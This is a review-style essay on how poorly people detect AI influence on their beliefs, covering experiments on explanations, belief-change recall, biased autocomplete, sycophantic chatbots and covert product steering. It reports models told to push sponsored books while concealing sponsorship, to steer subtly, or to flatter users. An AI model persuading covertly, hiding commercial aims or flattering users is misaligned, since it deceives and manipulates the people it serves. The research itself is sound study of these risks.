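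In a second set of experiments, the explanations came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", with no reasons. People were more confident in the answers when the explanation was short than when there was none, and most confident when it was long. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not improve. Their score on this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

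Although longer explanations did not help, people's confidence tracked correctness better when the models' phrasing matched their internal probabilities, so that "I am not sure" went with the doubtful answers. This only works if the wording is honest. A model instructed to push a false answer could just as easily output "I am sure."

These participants rated the AI's answer rather than their own understanding. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, came closer to Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. They gave 102 university students four questions, such as how zips work. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned explanations the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same texts on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third read nothing. All the students then predicted how well they could explain each topic, wrote an explanation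 and rated it.

The chatbot group's ratings dropped the most between prediction and self-assessment, by 0.90 points more than in the group that read nothing and 0.54 more than in the group that read the same text. The 0.54-point difference must come from having asked a chatbot for the text. Perhaps the students treated the chatbot's knowledge as partly their own, as people did with the scientists' knowledge of made-up phenomena.

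A bigger drop can mean either that people expected too much or that they then did worse. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, the preprint of the experiment, reports that the chatbot group wrote less accurate explanations. They may have read the text less carefully because they could just ask the chatbot for it. In that case, the chatbot reduced what they learned, and they didn't account for this in their predictions. Either way, the students who had used the chatbot were the worst at judging what they had learned, though with about 34 people per group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

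Other experiments had similar results. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw diagrams of how an AI system had reached its decisions, with and without a written explanation by a language model. The explanation raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26, and nearly all of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in self-rated understanding. In *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education* (2025), a small trial, a chatbot made medical students more confident about applying what they had read but did not significantly improve their test results.

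Greater confidence is not a problem when real understanding also improves, as it sometimes does. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted how a language model would answer altered versions of a question. Seeing the model's explanation of its original answer made them more confident and more accurate.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants studied explanations of an AI system's decisions and then predicted its decisions in 20 new cases. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the explanations were only 70% or 55% correct, people predicted much less accurately, but 40% and 37% still said they understood. On average across the groups, self-ratings had a correlation of at most 0.24 with prediction accuracy. The ratings correlated much more strongly with each other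 (0.65 to 0.83), which suggests that they all reflected one general impression of the explanation's quality. Self-ratings matched performance only among people who had fully correct explanations and predicted well, and a user cannot know whether they belong to that group.

### Explaining it back

The obvious remedy is to close the chat and explain the matter in one's own words, and there is good evidence that this helps people judge how much they have learned. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 participants studied an academic concept and solved a logic puzzle with one of four AI systems. Those with a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Those whose system had them explain the material themselves had the closest match between felt and actual understanding, though they found it harder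 work. Those given guided hints learned the most.

Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, found something similar with physics videos. In an experiment with 244 students, those who had to apply a video's content to a new situation overrated their understanding by 0.69 standard deviations less than those who only watched. Students who knew little physics beforehand were the most prone to overrating their understanding.

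But all of these studies used true material. A false explanation can also have steps that each cause the next, which is what Rozenblit and Keil asked of their participants. For example, a false explanation of why a thrown ball goes up and comes down is that the throw gives it an upward force, which gradually runs out as the ball climbs. At the top the force equals gravity, so the ball stops for an instant, and then the force drops below gravity and the ball falls. Most people could repeat this after one reading, but nothing pushes the ball upwards once it has left the hand. It rises because it is already moving, and gravity slows it from the start.

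A reader who repeats this account perfectly finds no gap, because there is none. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer count this case as an illusion of understanding, because the learner wrongly believes the explanation is correct, but they grant that the learner's judgement of having understood it is, in a narrow sense, accurate. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos*, which they cite, found that videos teaching common mistakes as correct physics could leave viewers feeling they had understood the subject well.

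Judging an explanation by whether one can explain it back could even favour falsehood. True accounts often include exceptions and awkward details, which someone inventing an account can leave out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader distrusts every explanation they can't reproduce, and that they fail to reproduce 30 of 100 false explanations and 45 of 100 true ones. Their d' is then about −0.40, meaning they distrust true explanations more often than false ones. The result would be reversed for muddled falsehoods, like the early chatbot answers that contradicted themselves. The direction depends on which kind of explanation is easier to follow, and developers train chatbots to be easy to follow whatever they are saying.

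A reader who can't fill a gap in an AI's explanation may well blame their own memory and ask the AI, which can produce a plausible missing step. Failing to explain something may also make people defer more to experts. Meyers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people tried and failed to explain how trade with China affects the American economy. The participants then revised their opinions more when told what economists thought than when told that the public thought the same. Deferring to economists about trade is sensible, but a reader who sees the chatbot as the expert would rely more on the source that misled them. In an MIT thesis, *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, Humiston argues for the opposite effect, so it isn't clear how general this deference is.

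Explaining back is most useful against a false conclusion when the reader explains how the reasons lead to it, instead of repeating the reasons. Someone who can recite that vaccine makers freeze-dry their products may still be unable to explain how freeze-drying could warm the planet more than all the world's cars. Even this would not expose the error in the account of the thrown ball, because its conclusion follows from its steps. A reader needs a fact from outside the explanation to refute it. If an upward push were slowly running out, the ball would lose little speed at first and more later, but measurements show that, apart from air resistance, it loses speed at the same rate all the way up.

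## Noticing that one's own belief has changed

A reader who can't find the flaw in an explanation might still notice that it changed their mind. Someone who doubted a tax proposal before talking to a chatbot and favours it afterwards could treat the change as a reason to look again at what the chatbot told them. But to notice the change, they have to compare their current view with their earlier one, which they usually know only from memory.

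### Explaining one's own judgements

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments that asked people to explain their behaviour when the researchers knew what had influenced it. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. A person can be unaware of what influenced them, of their own response to it, or of the connection between the two. Chatbot users know about the possible influence because they have just read the message, but they can still fail to notice that their opinion changed or that the chatbot changed it.

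In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, much as a stranger would. A good explanation is a very plausible cause for a change of mind, so a user who notices that their belief has changed will probably credit the quality of the reasons.

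Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended verbal reports. Ericsson and Simon's defence works best for thoughts that people report as they have them, for example while solving a puzzle aloud. Explaining afterwards why one came to hold an opinion is harder, and here those who doubt such reports have the better case.

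### Remembering the new view as the old one

In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own position on how much say students should have over their courses. Students who felt free to refuse shifted towards what they had written. The researchers asked some of them to recall the opinion they had reported before the essay, and their answers matched their new opinion, so as far as these students could tell, their opinion had not changed.

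*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes a similar result from 1973. High-school students discussed whether to bus pupils between districts to achieve racial integration. Each small group was made up of students who shared the same view, plus someone working for the researchers who argued strongly for the other side. Students moved towards that person's position, then remembered their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than to those they had reported at the start.

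Wolfe and Williams tested whether the same thing happens when people read about evidence. At the start of a semester, psychology students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited only those with clear views (1 to 3 or 7 to 9). Six to eleven weeks later, these students read a one-sided text of nearly 2,000 words on the research, which either supported or contradicted their view. They rated the statement again, handed in the sheet, and then tried to recall their original answer. The first experiment had 128 students and the second had 117.

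In the table, 1 means full commitment to the side the student started on and 9 means full commitment to the other side.

| | Original rating | After reading | Original rating, as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contradicted the reader, experiment 1 | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Text contradicted the reader, experiment 2 | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Text supported the reader, experiment 1 | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
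| Text supported the reader, experiment 2 | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read a text that contradicted their beliefs changed those beliefs by 1.79 points in the first experiment and 1.74 in the second. Going by their own recollections, the change was 0.44 points in both experiments, about a quarter of the actual change.

The text doesn't account for all of this gap. People chosen for strong answers tend to give milder ones the second time, and a number is hard to remember for two months. The students whose text supported their views give a rough measure of these effects, because their recollections also drifted, by 0.42 points in each experiment. After subtracting their figures from the other group's, roughly two-thirds of the remaining shift still goes unrecalled. A user should be better at recalling what they thought ten minutes ago, though these experiments didn't test so short a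 delay.

Students who understood the text better were no better at recalling what they used to believe, whether understanding was measured by the sentences they recognised, the questions they answered or the evidence they listed. Explaining an argument back may therefore help someone understand it without helping them notice how much it has changed their belief.

The psychologist Michael Ross suggested in 1989 that people reconstruct a past attitude by starting from their present one and considering whether such attitudes tend to change. Most people assume their opinions are stable, so they conclude that they always thought roughly what they think now. When they expect change, they overestimate how much they have changed. In a 1984 experiment by Ross and Michael Conway, people who took a study-skills course that did little to improve their skills later recalled their original skills as worse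 than they had reported at the time, which made the course look effective. A user who asks a chatbot to teach them something also expects to change, and might perceive progress that didn't happen.

Wolfe and Williams point to a related pattern in research on polarisation. After reading evidence on both sides of a controversial issue, people often say their attitudes have become more extreme, but ratings taken before and after mostly don't show this change. So asking users whether a chatbot changed their minds is a poor substitute for comparing their views before and after, whether they say yes or no.

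### Defending an answer one never gave

In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a magic trick to study how well people know their own attitudes. They asked 160 people in Sweden how far they agreed with 12 statements about moral principles and current issues, presented on a clipboard. As the participants turned the pages, the back of the clipboard pulled off a strip of paper with some of the statements on it, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that governments should be allowed to do so.

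The researchers then asked participants to read aloud and explain some of their answers, including two of the reversed ones. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The researchers call this failure to notice a switched answer "choice blindness."

They repeated the trick with 162 voters in the weeks before Sweden's 2010 election, altering their answers on policy to favour the rival political bloc. Voters spotted no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of voters accepted the resulting overall political score. Almost half were then willing to consider voting for that bloc.

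Some of these people may have been polite, or assumed they had misread the statement. An answer ticked in a few seconds may also not reflect a strong conviction. However, a 2018 paper by Strandberg and colleagues counts against politeness as the whole explanation. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people, those who accepted an altered answer still leaned towards it a week later, and the shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for it.

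Choice blindness differs from persuasion because the experimenters offered no reasons and the participants supplied their own. These participants could defend opinions they had never expressed, so people who wonder whether an opinion is really theirs may not be able to tell by asking whether they can defend it.

### The belief that other people are the ones influenced

People also tend to think a message affects others more than themselves, which W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. In a 2008 experiment by Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton, students read conspiracy theories about the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. They then rated how much they and their classmates agreed with the theories after reading, and how much they had agreed before. A comparison with similar students who had read nothing showed that the readers estimated their classmates' change accurately but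 underestimated their own.

Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (2002) tried to break this sense of immunity while teaching students to recognise advertisements that use fake experts. Telling students that they too were vulnerable added little. Other students first wrote down how convincing they found one such advertisement. The researchers then referred them to their answers and told them that if they had found it even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. These students resisted later deceptive advertisements best. Their own answers seem to have convinced them that they were vulnerable when a general warning, which they could apply to everyone else, did not.

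Some people who say that a message left them unmoved are nevertheless right. Most people can even be less influenced than average, if a few are influenced a great deal. Many messages also change few minds. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 Americans each discussed three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with a chatbot. Participants' opinion ratings changed after about 37% of the discussions, so if they had all claimed each time that their opinion hadn't changed, they would have been right about 63% of the time.

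This is a fair objection to treating every denial as an illusion, but it doesn't show that people can detect changes in their own beliefs. Someone who always answers "no" is also right 63% of the time. To show awareness, people whose beliefs changed would have to report a change more often than people whose beliefs stayed the same. The same comparison of hits and false alarms applies to spotting manipulative messages.

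### Writing with a biased assistant

Bem and McConnell's students wrote their own essays. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested what happens when an AI helps with the wording. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

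In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 as they typed, which they could accept with the tab key. Each suggestion was about 24 words long and slanted in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the assistant's influence did not come only from the information it gave.

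About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, but their attitudes still differed in the direction of its suggestions. They were not a random sample, since they had chosen to ignore the suggestions. But people who reject every suggestion are probably the ones who disagree most, which should have made an effect harder to find.

The second experiment used GPT-4 and four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had recorded the opinions of the 1,097 participants weeks before the writing task, so they could measure each person's shift directly. Participants who used the biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

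Few participants seem to have noticed any change in their views. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most also denied it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. The denials are better evidence, because the first figure has no comparison with an even-handed assistant. Some of the people who denied any influence surely hadn't changed their views, but the group as a whole must have been affected, since it moved by an average of nearly half a point out of a possible four.

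In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, although the researchers had expected that telling people would protect them. Naaman confirmed the result to Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. This may be because their participants could argue back, whereas people using a writing assistant are busy making a case that the assistant helped them choose.

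Telling people afterwards that an assistant was biased can fail because they still have to work out how much it changed their opinion. Someone who learns that an assistant was biased towards abolishing the death penalty, but remembers their old opinion as much like their new one, will think they have nothing to correct. The corrective conversations in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments did lower belief, but they also gave people specific rebuttals of what the first AI had told them.

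The researchers don't know why writing with the assistant changes attitudes. People might adjust their views to fit what they wrote, infer their views from it, or have the assistant's arguments freshest in mind. They might not experience any of these as persuasion, because the essay is their own.

### Chatbots that agree

A chatbot can also change how extreme or certain a user's view is without changing which side the user is on. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it excessively agrees with or flatters users. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to affirm the person's view, told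 it to challenge that view, or gave it no instruction. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

Participants rated their attitude and their certainty before and after talking to a chatbot. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while challenging chatbots did the reverse. The researchers had set the agreeable chatbots to support whatever the person believed and the challenging ones to oppose it. People still rated the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, apparently because they took agreement as a sign of neutrality.

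The third experiment tested validation and facts separately. Some chatbots praised or doubted the person's view without adding information, and others gave facts supporting only one side. The one-sided facts accounted for the more extreme and certain attitudes, while the validation mainly accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Watching for compliments would therefore not help a user notice the one-sided facts that changed attitudes.

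*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The chatbot sided with some participants and against others. Those it sided with rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, were less willing to apologise or make amends, and trusted the chatbot more. When participants described the chatbot in their own words, the two groups called it objective or fair about equally often.

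The design limits what this shows about flattery. Cheng and colleagues told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so both groups talked to a model whose verdict was fixed in advance. Participants also rated themselves only after the conversation, so some of the gap may come from the hostile chatbot talking people out of a fair opinion of themselves. The equal ratings do show that people couldn't tell, or didn't mind, that the verdict was fixed.

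The wording may have helped. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a user admits having pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. In the tone of a counsellor's report, the model calls the behaviour unconventional and attributes it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship, but never says that it was right. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, says in the same piece that users know that models flatter them but not that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

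In a later reply to a critic, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes, Cheng and colleagues added that sycophancy did more harm to participants who saw the AI as more objective. Believing that the AI is neutral may make people less wary, but it is equally possible that participants saw the AI as more objective because it had told them they were right.

Naveed and Fain's results are less alarming. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with no instructions and with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. In each of the four conditions, people changed their rating in 36% to 39% of discussions and became more confident on average. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the chatbot told to put accuracy first, compared with 3.6% with the one given no instructions, and people rated the chatbot told to put accuracy first as less respectful.

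These findings conflict with those of Rathje and colleagues less than they seem to. The count of changed ratings doesn't show the direction of change, and about 28% of discussions with the ordinary chatbot ended in a stronger opinion, compared with 19% for the accuracy-focused one. The ordinary chatbot was also already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on standard tests, so it was a weak contrast with the sycophantic versions. The experiment had only about 50 people per chatbot, so it could also have missed modest differences.

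*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how a person could become too certain without making any mistake that introspection would reveal. Suppose a user is trying to discover the rule behind a set of numbers up to 100. The rule is "even numbers", but the user suspects "multiples of four". There are 50 even numbers and 25 multiples of four, so each multiple of four is twice as likely to appear if the user's guess is right. If the chatbot picks examples to fit the guess, such as 12, 40, 8, 64 and 28, each one doubles the user's odds that the guess is right, so five examples raise them 32-fold. This reasoning is sound for someone who believes the examples are a fair sample. But in a fair sample of even numbers, about half would not be multiples of four, and the first of those would refute the guess.

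In the paper's experiment, where the rule was also even numbers, an ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to confirm people's guesses. Of its users, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of people who saw random examples. Users who examined their own thinking would have found a reasonable inference from the evidence they had, because the fault lay in how the chatbot had chosen that evidence.

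People sometimes realise later that an AI changed what they believed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who discovered that their confidence in their work was based on flattery, and who then lost motivation and doubted whether the work was any good. Accounts like these come only from people who found out, so they can't show how many never do.

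### Writing the belief down first

Wolfe and Williams could measure what their students had forgotten because they had the students' original answers. A person can keep a similar record by writing down, before a conversation, the claim in one sentence, how much they believe it on a scale from 0 to 100, and how sure they are of that rating. Similarly, Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI for help, so that he at least knows the original idea was his.

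A written rating stays the same even if the person's memory of it changes. Wolfe and Williams's students remembered their old answers in a way that suggested a shift of less than half a point, but looking up those answers would have shown them a shift of nearly 1.8 points. Recording confidence matters because a conversation with an agreeable chatbot may make an opinion firmer without changing it. Giving the second rating before looking at the first also helps, since people may otherwise stay close to the old number to appear consistent to themselves.

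A single pair of ratings is still a rough measure. Many opinions are vague until someone asks for them, and a person may give slightly different numbers on two days without having heard anything new. Naveed and Fain had no group that skipped the conversation, so some of the changes they counted may have been random variation. When GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, it shifted ratings about 12 points towards its conclusion. If the difference between a person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points when nothing had happened in between (an invented figure), a shift of at least 12 points in that direction would occur by chance about 12% of the time. An average shift that large over ten conversations would almost never occur by chance, so a running record is much more informative than one entry.

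People are also unlikely to make such a record unless they expect to be influenced. They might note their views before asking a chatbot about a medical treatment or an election, but hardly anyone would do so before letting an assistant finish a sentence in an email.

Even a reliable record of how someone's belief changed doesn't show whether the change was justified, since an honest explanation and a deceptive one can lead to the same ratings before and after. A record that shows no change doesn't prove that the chatbot had no influence, either. The people who kept a wrong guess about the number rule did so because the chatbot showed them only examples that fitted it. They would have recorded the same belief both times, with more confidence the second time.

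## How often people notice that an AI is steering them

People who write down their beliefs before and after a conversation can see that their views changed, but not whether anyone meant to change them. Most experiments that ask people directly whether they noticed steering involve shopping, where companies have an obvious reason to steer people and choices are easy to count.

### Choosing a book

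*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books each person saw "sponsored", so someone choosing without any influence would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They did not tell most participants about the sponsorship.

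The experiment had five versions:

- **Search.** Sponsored books appeared at the top of each page of results.
- **Neutral chat.** The chatbot displayed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, using the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuading chat.** The researchers told the chatbot to push the sponsored book strongly, by whatever strategy worked, and never to reveal that it was sponsored.
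- **Labelled chat.** The chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed chat.** The chatbot had to persuade so subtly that participants would not notice any bias.

Each chat used one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the choice of model made no significant difference. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the favoured books from a list of all the books they had seen.

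| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade made people more than twice as likely to choose a sponsored book, yet fewer than one in four reported any bias. The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its aim, but it still raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 14 percentage points compared with the neutral chat.

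The detection score combines the two columns before it, and the table shows each group's average. Participants who reported no bias score 0. The others score the share of the books they named that were sponsored, so someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50%. Salvi and colleagues describe the 17.9% as the share of participants who identified the promoted books. That is only roughly right, because participants can get partial credit and lose nothing for sponsored books they failed to name. The average is low mainly because few people reported bias. Those who did in the persuading chat usually named sponsored books.

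### Noticing and guessing

Some people will say they noticed bias whatever they saw. In the search group, 11.7% reported bias, which gives a rough false-alarm rate. The rate is rough because the search engine did favour sponsored books by listing them first, so "yes" was strictly the correct answer. But only 24.4% of the books these participants named were sponsored, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so most of them were probably reacting to something else.

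Measured against that rate, d' is about 0.43 for the persuading chat and 0.14 for the concealed one. The 0.14 is lower than the 0.20 in Bond and DePaulo's review for people trying to tell lies from truths, and chance could explain the difference it is based on, between 14.6% and 11.7%. With the neutral chat as the baseline, the two figures are only slightly higher, at 0.48 and 0.19.

People who reported bias in the concealed chat named sponsored books far more often than they would have by guessing, so a few did notice the steering. If everyone who noticed named only sponsored books, and the others who reported bias did no better than the search group, then about 16% of participants noticed the steering in the persuading chat and about 8% in the concealed one.

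Salvi and colleagues conclude that in all three persuading conditions, the chatbot influenced substantially more people than noticed it. This is clear for the unlabelled persuading chat, where the share choosing a sponsored book was 34 points higher than in the neutral chat and only 22% reported bias. It is less clear for the other two, because many people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. Concealed persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 14 points, about the same as the share who reported bias (14.6%). Labelled persuasion raised it by 29 points, and 39.9% reported bias. These are group averages, so the people who noticed may not have been the ones whose choice changed.

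### Underselling the alternatives

The chatbots' methods may partly explain why so few people noticed. Salvi and colleagues had three language models look for 11 tactics in the book descriptions. In the persuading chat, nearly all descriptions of sponsored books used superlatives or emotional language, and they were on average 67 words longer than the descriptions of other books. The descriptions rarely contained outright false claims.

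The tactics that best predicted whether someone chose the sponsored book involved the other books. The chatbots added caveats and warnings to them, or described them too flatly to give anyone a reason to want them. Shoppers who watched for exaggerated praise could easily have missed this, because they would have had to notice a lack of enthusiasm for four books they knew nothing about. The chatbots chose tactics in response to each conversation, so the tactics may not have caused the choices.

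In the concealed chat, the models toned down the most lopsided treatment. Descriptions of sponsored options were only 29 words longer than those of the alternatives, and flat descriptions of the alternatives became much less common. The chatbots still added caveats to the alternatives fairly often, which a customer could take for honesty.

### Labels, and what people learned later

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without the label and warning and 55.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15 percentage points to an increase of 4, so a useful effect is still possible. The researchers ran the labelled chat two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

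Surprisingly, 60% of people who had read a warning and seen the labels reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that they noticed which books were sponsored but didn't connect this to the way the chatbot was arguing. They may instead have understood the connection but not thought "bias" was the right word for a promotion that the shop had openly declared, in which case the question understates how much they noticed.

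The debriefing offers some evidence for the researchers' explanation. Participants could keep the book they chose or swap it for a dollar. The researchers then told them about the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by 5.2 percentage points in the persuading chat, from 37.6% to 32.4%, and by 5.0 points in the labelled chat. If people had already learned everything they cared about from the labels, the debriefing should have changed fewer minds in the labelled group. In the search group, the share fell by only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

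These changes were small, and people kept their books about equally often in every group. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. But this test could not have detected much regret. The books cost an average of $7.40, and most people in every group preferred a dollar to their book, so they had little attachment to lose. Among people who had initially kept their book, about 17% in the persuading chat gave it up after the debriefing, compared with 8% in the search group.

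### Two novels and a direct question

An earlier experiment found a much higher detection rate. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Britain talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant for up to ten minutes and then chose between two novels by Haruki Murakami. The researchers instructed the assistant to steer some people subtly towards *Norwegian Wood* and others towards *Kafka on the Shore*, without lying. Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants said afterwards that the assistant had tried to influence their choice.

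In one conversation, a participant said they mostly liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant replied that *Kafka on the Shore*, which has talking cats, might feel closer to fantasy. But it suggested trying the more realistic *Norwegian Wood* as a change. When the participant asked about *Kafka*, the assistant described it and added that its unresolved mysteries might frustrate some readers. The participant leaned towards *Norwegian Wood* and thanked the assistant.

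The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant. Werner and colleagues argue that it didn't need one because a neutral assistant's results would fall between those of the two steering groups. That is reasonable for the choice of book, but it doesn't show how many people would report steering by a neutral assistant, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 61% who reported it here. A follow-up question provides a partial check. Of the people who reported steering, 96.3% named the right book. Someone guessing between two books is right half the time, so the 3.7% who were wrong suggest that about as many guessed correctly. Excluding both groups leaves about 57% of all participants who could really tell they were being steered.

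The steering had a significant effect even on people who noticed it, though the effect may have been somewhat stronger among those who didn't (p = 0.09). Reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. Those who noticed may have recognised a sales pitch and still found it persuasive, or simply liked the sound of the book. They may also have realised too late. The researchers asked about steering only after people had chosen, and the question itself may have prompted some of them to look back and work it out.

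### Manipulative replies beside honest ones

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report the highest detection rates in *The Siren Song of LLMs*. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, about 11 short scenarios. Each scenario had two replies to the same request, one with a manipulative feature, and participants said whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. In one scenario, a user asks which colour of light would help them fall asleep. Both replies recommend warm colours, but one also lists night lights for sale, with prices.

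Thirty-one of the 34 participants recognised the product list as manipulative, and 31 recognised sexual role-play with a child as manipulative. Only 19 recognised needless padding, and only 17 recognised excessive flattery. People who missed these often considered them normal chatbot behaviour, or looked only at whether the reply answered the question. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were not consistently better at spotting manipulation.

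Shi and colleagues report that people recognised the manipulative reply in 310 of 374 cases, or 82.9%. They also report that participants recognised it in an average of about 7.5 of the 11 scenarios, or 68%. The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer explained what the scenario was about, because Shi and colleagues first report that 17 people recognised the flattery and later refer to 25.

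Seeing both replies helped people in a way that an ordinary conversation doesn't, because a real user would see only one. In another scenario, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and feel spiritually awakened, and in the manipulative reply the AI congratulates them. One participant found this "heart-warming", but after reading the other reply, in which the AI urged the user to talk to a healthcare provider, wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?"

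Here too, when participants recognised a reply as manipulative, they still preferred it to the neutral one 18% of the time. Some enjoyed the flattery, and one preferred an inflated but exact estimate of their IQ to a vague one.

### Advertisements in everyday answers

In the *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) experiment, 179 Americans used a chatbot for everyday tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. They thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. For two-thirds of them, the chatbot worked products into its replies about eight times per conversation on average. For half of this group, replies that contained advertising also had a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

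Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of people who received advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant remembered the chatbot mentioning Marvel in a story it wrote but considered this relevant. Another wasn't concerned by the mention of LinkedIn Learning because they thought it was a trustworthy brand. Some experienced users recognised the advertisements straight away because chatbots didn't usually promote products.

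About half of the people who had the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and very few clicked on it. Tang and Shin (2026) summarise their study in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* by saying that half did not notice advertising language in the replies. That is a broader claim, since someone can overlook a small link and still recognise an advertisement.

Tang and Shin advise users to be more suspicious when a chatbot mentions a new or little-known brand, because models pick up popular brands from their training data and mention them anyway. This advice could help with a meal plan that recommends an obscure calorie-counting app. It wouldn't have helped in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, who picked the sponsored books at random from the same lists of popular titles as the other books.

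### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What people saw | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, concealed chat | Many books, no warning | They noticed bias | 14.6% |
| Salvi and colleagues, persuading chat | Many books, no warning | They noticed bias | 22.3% |
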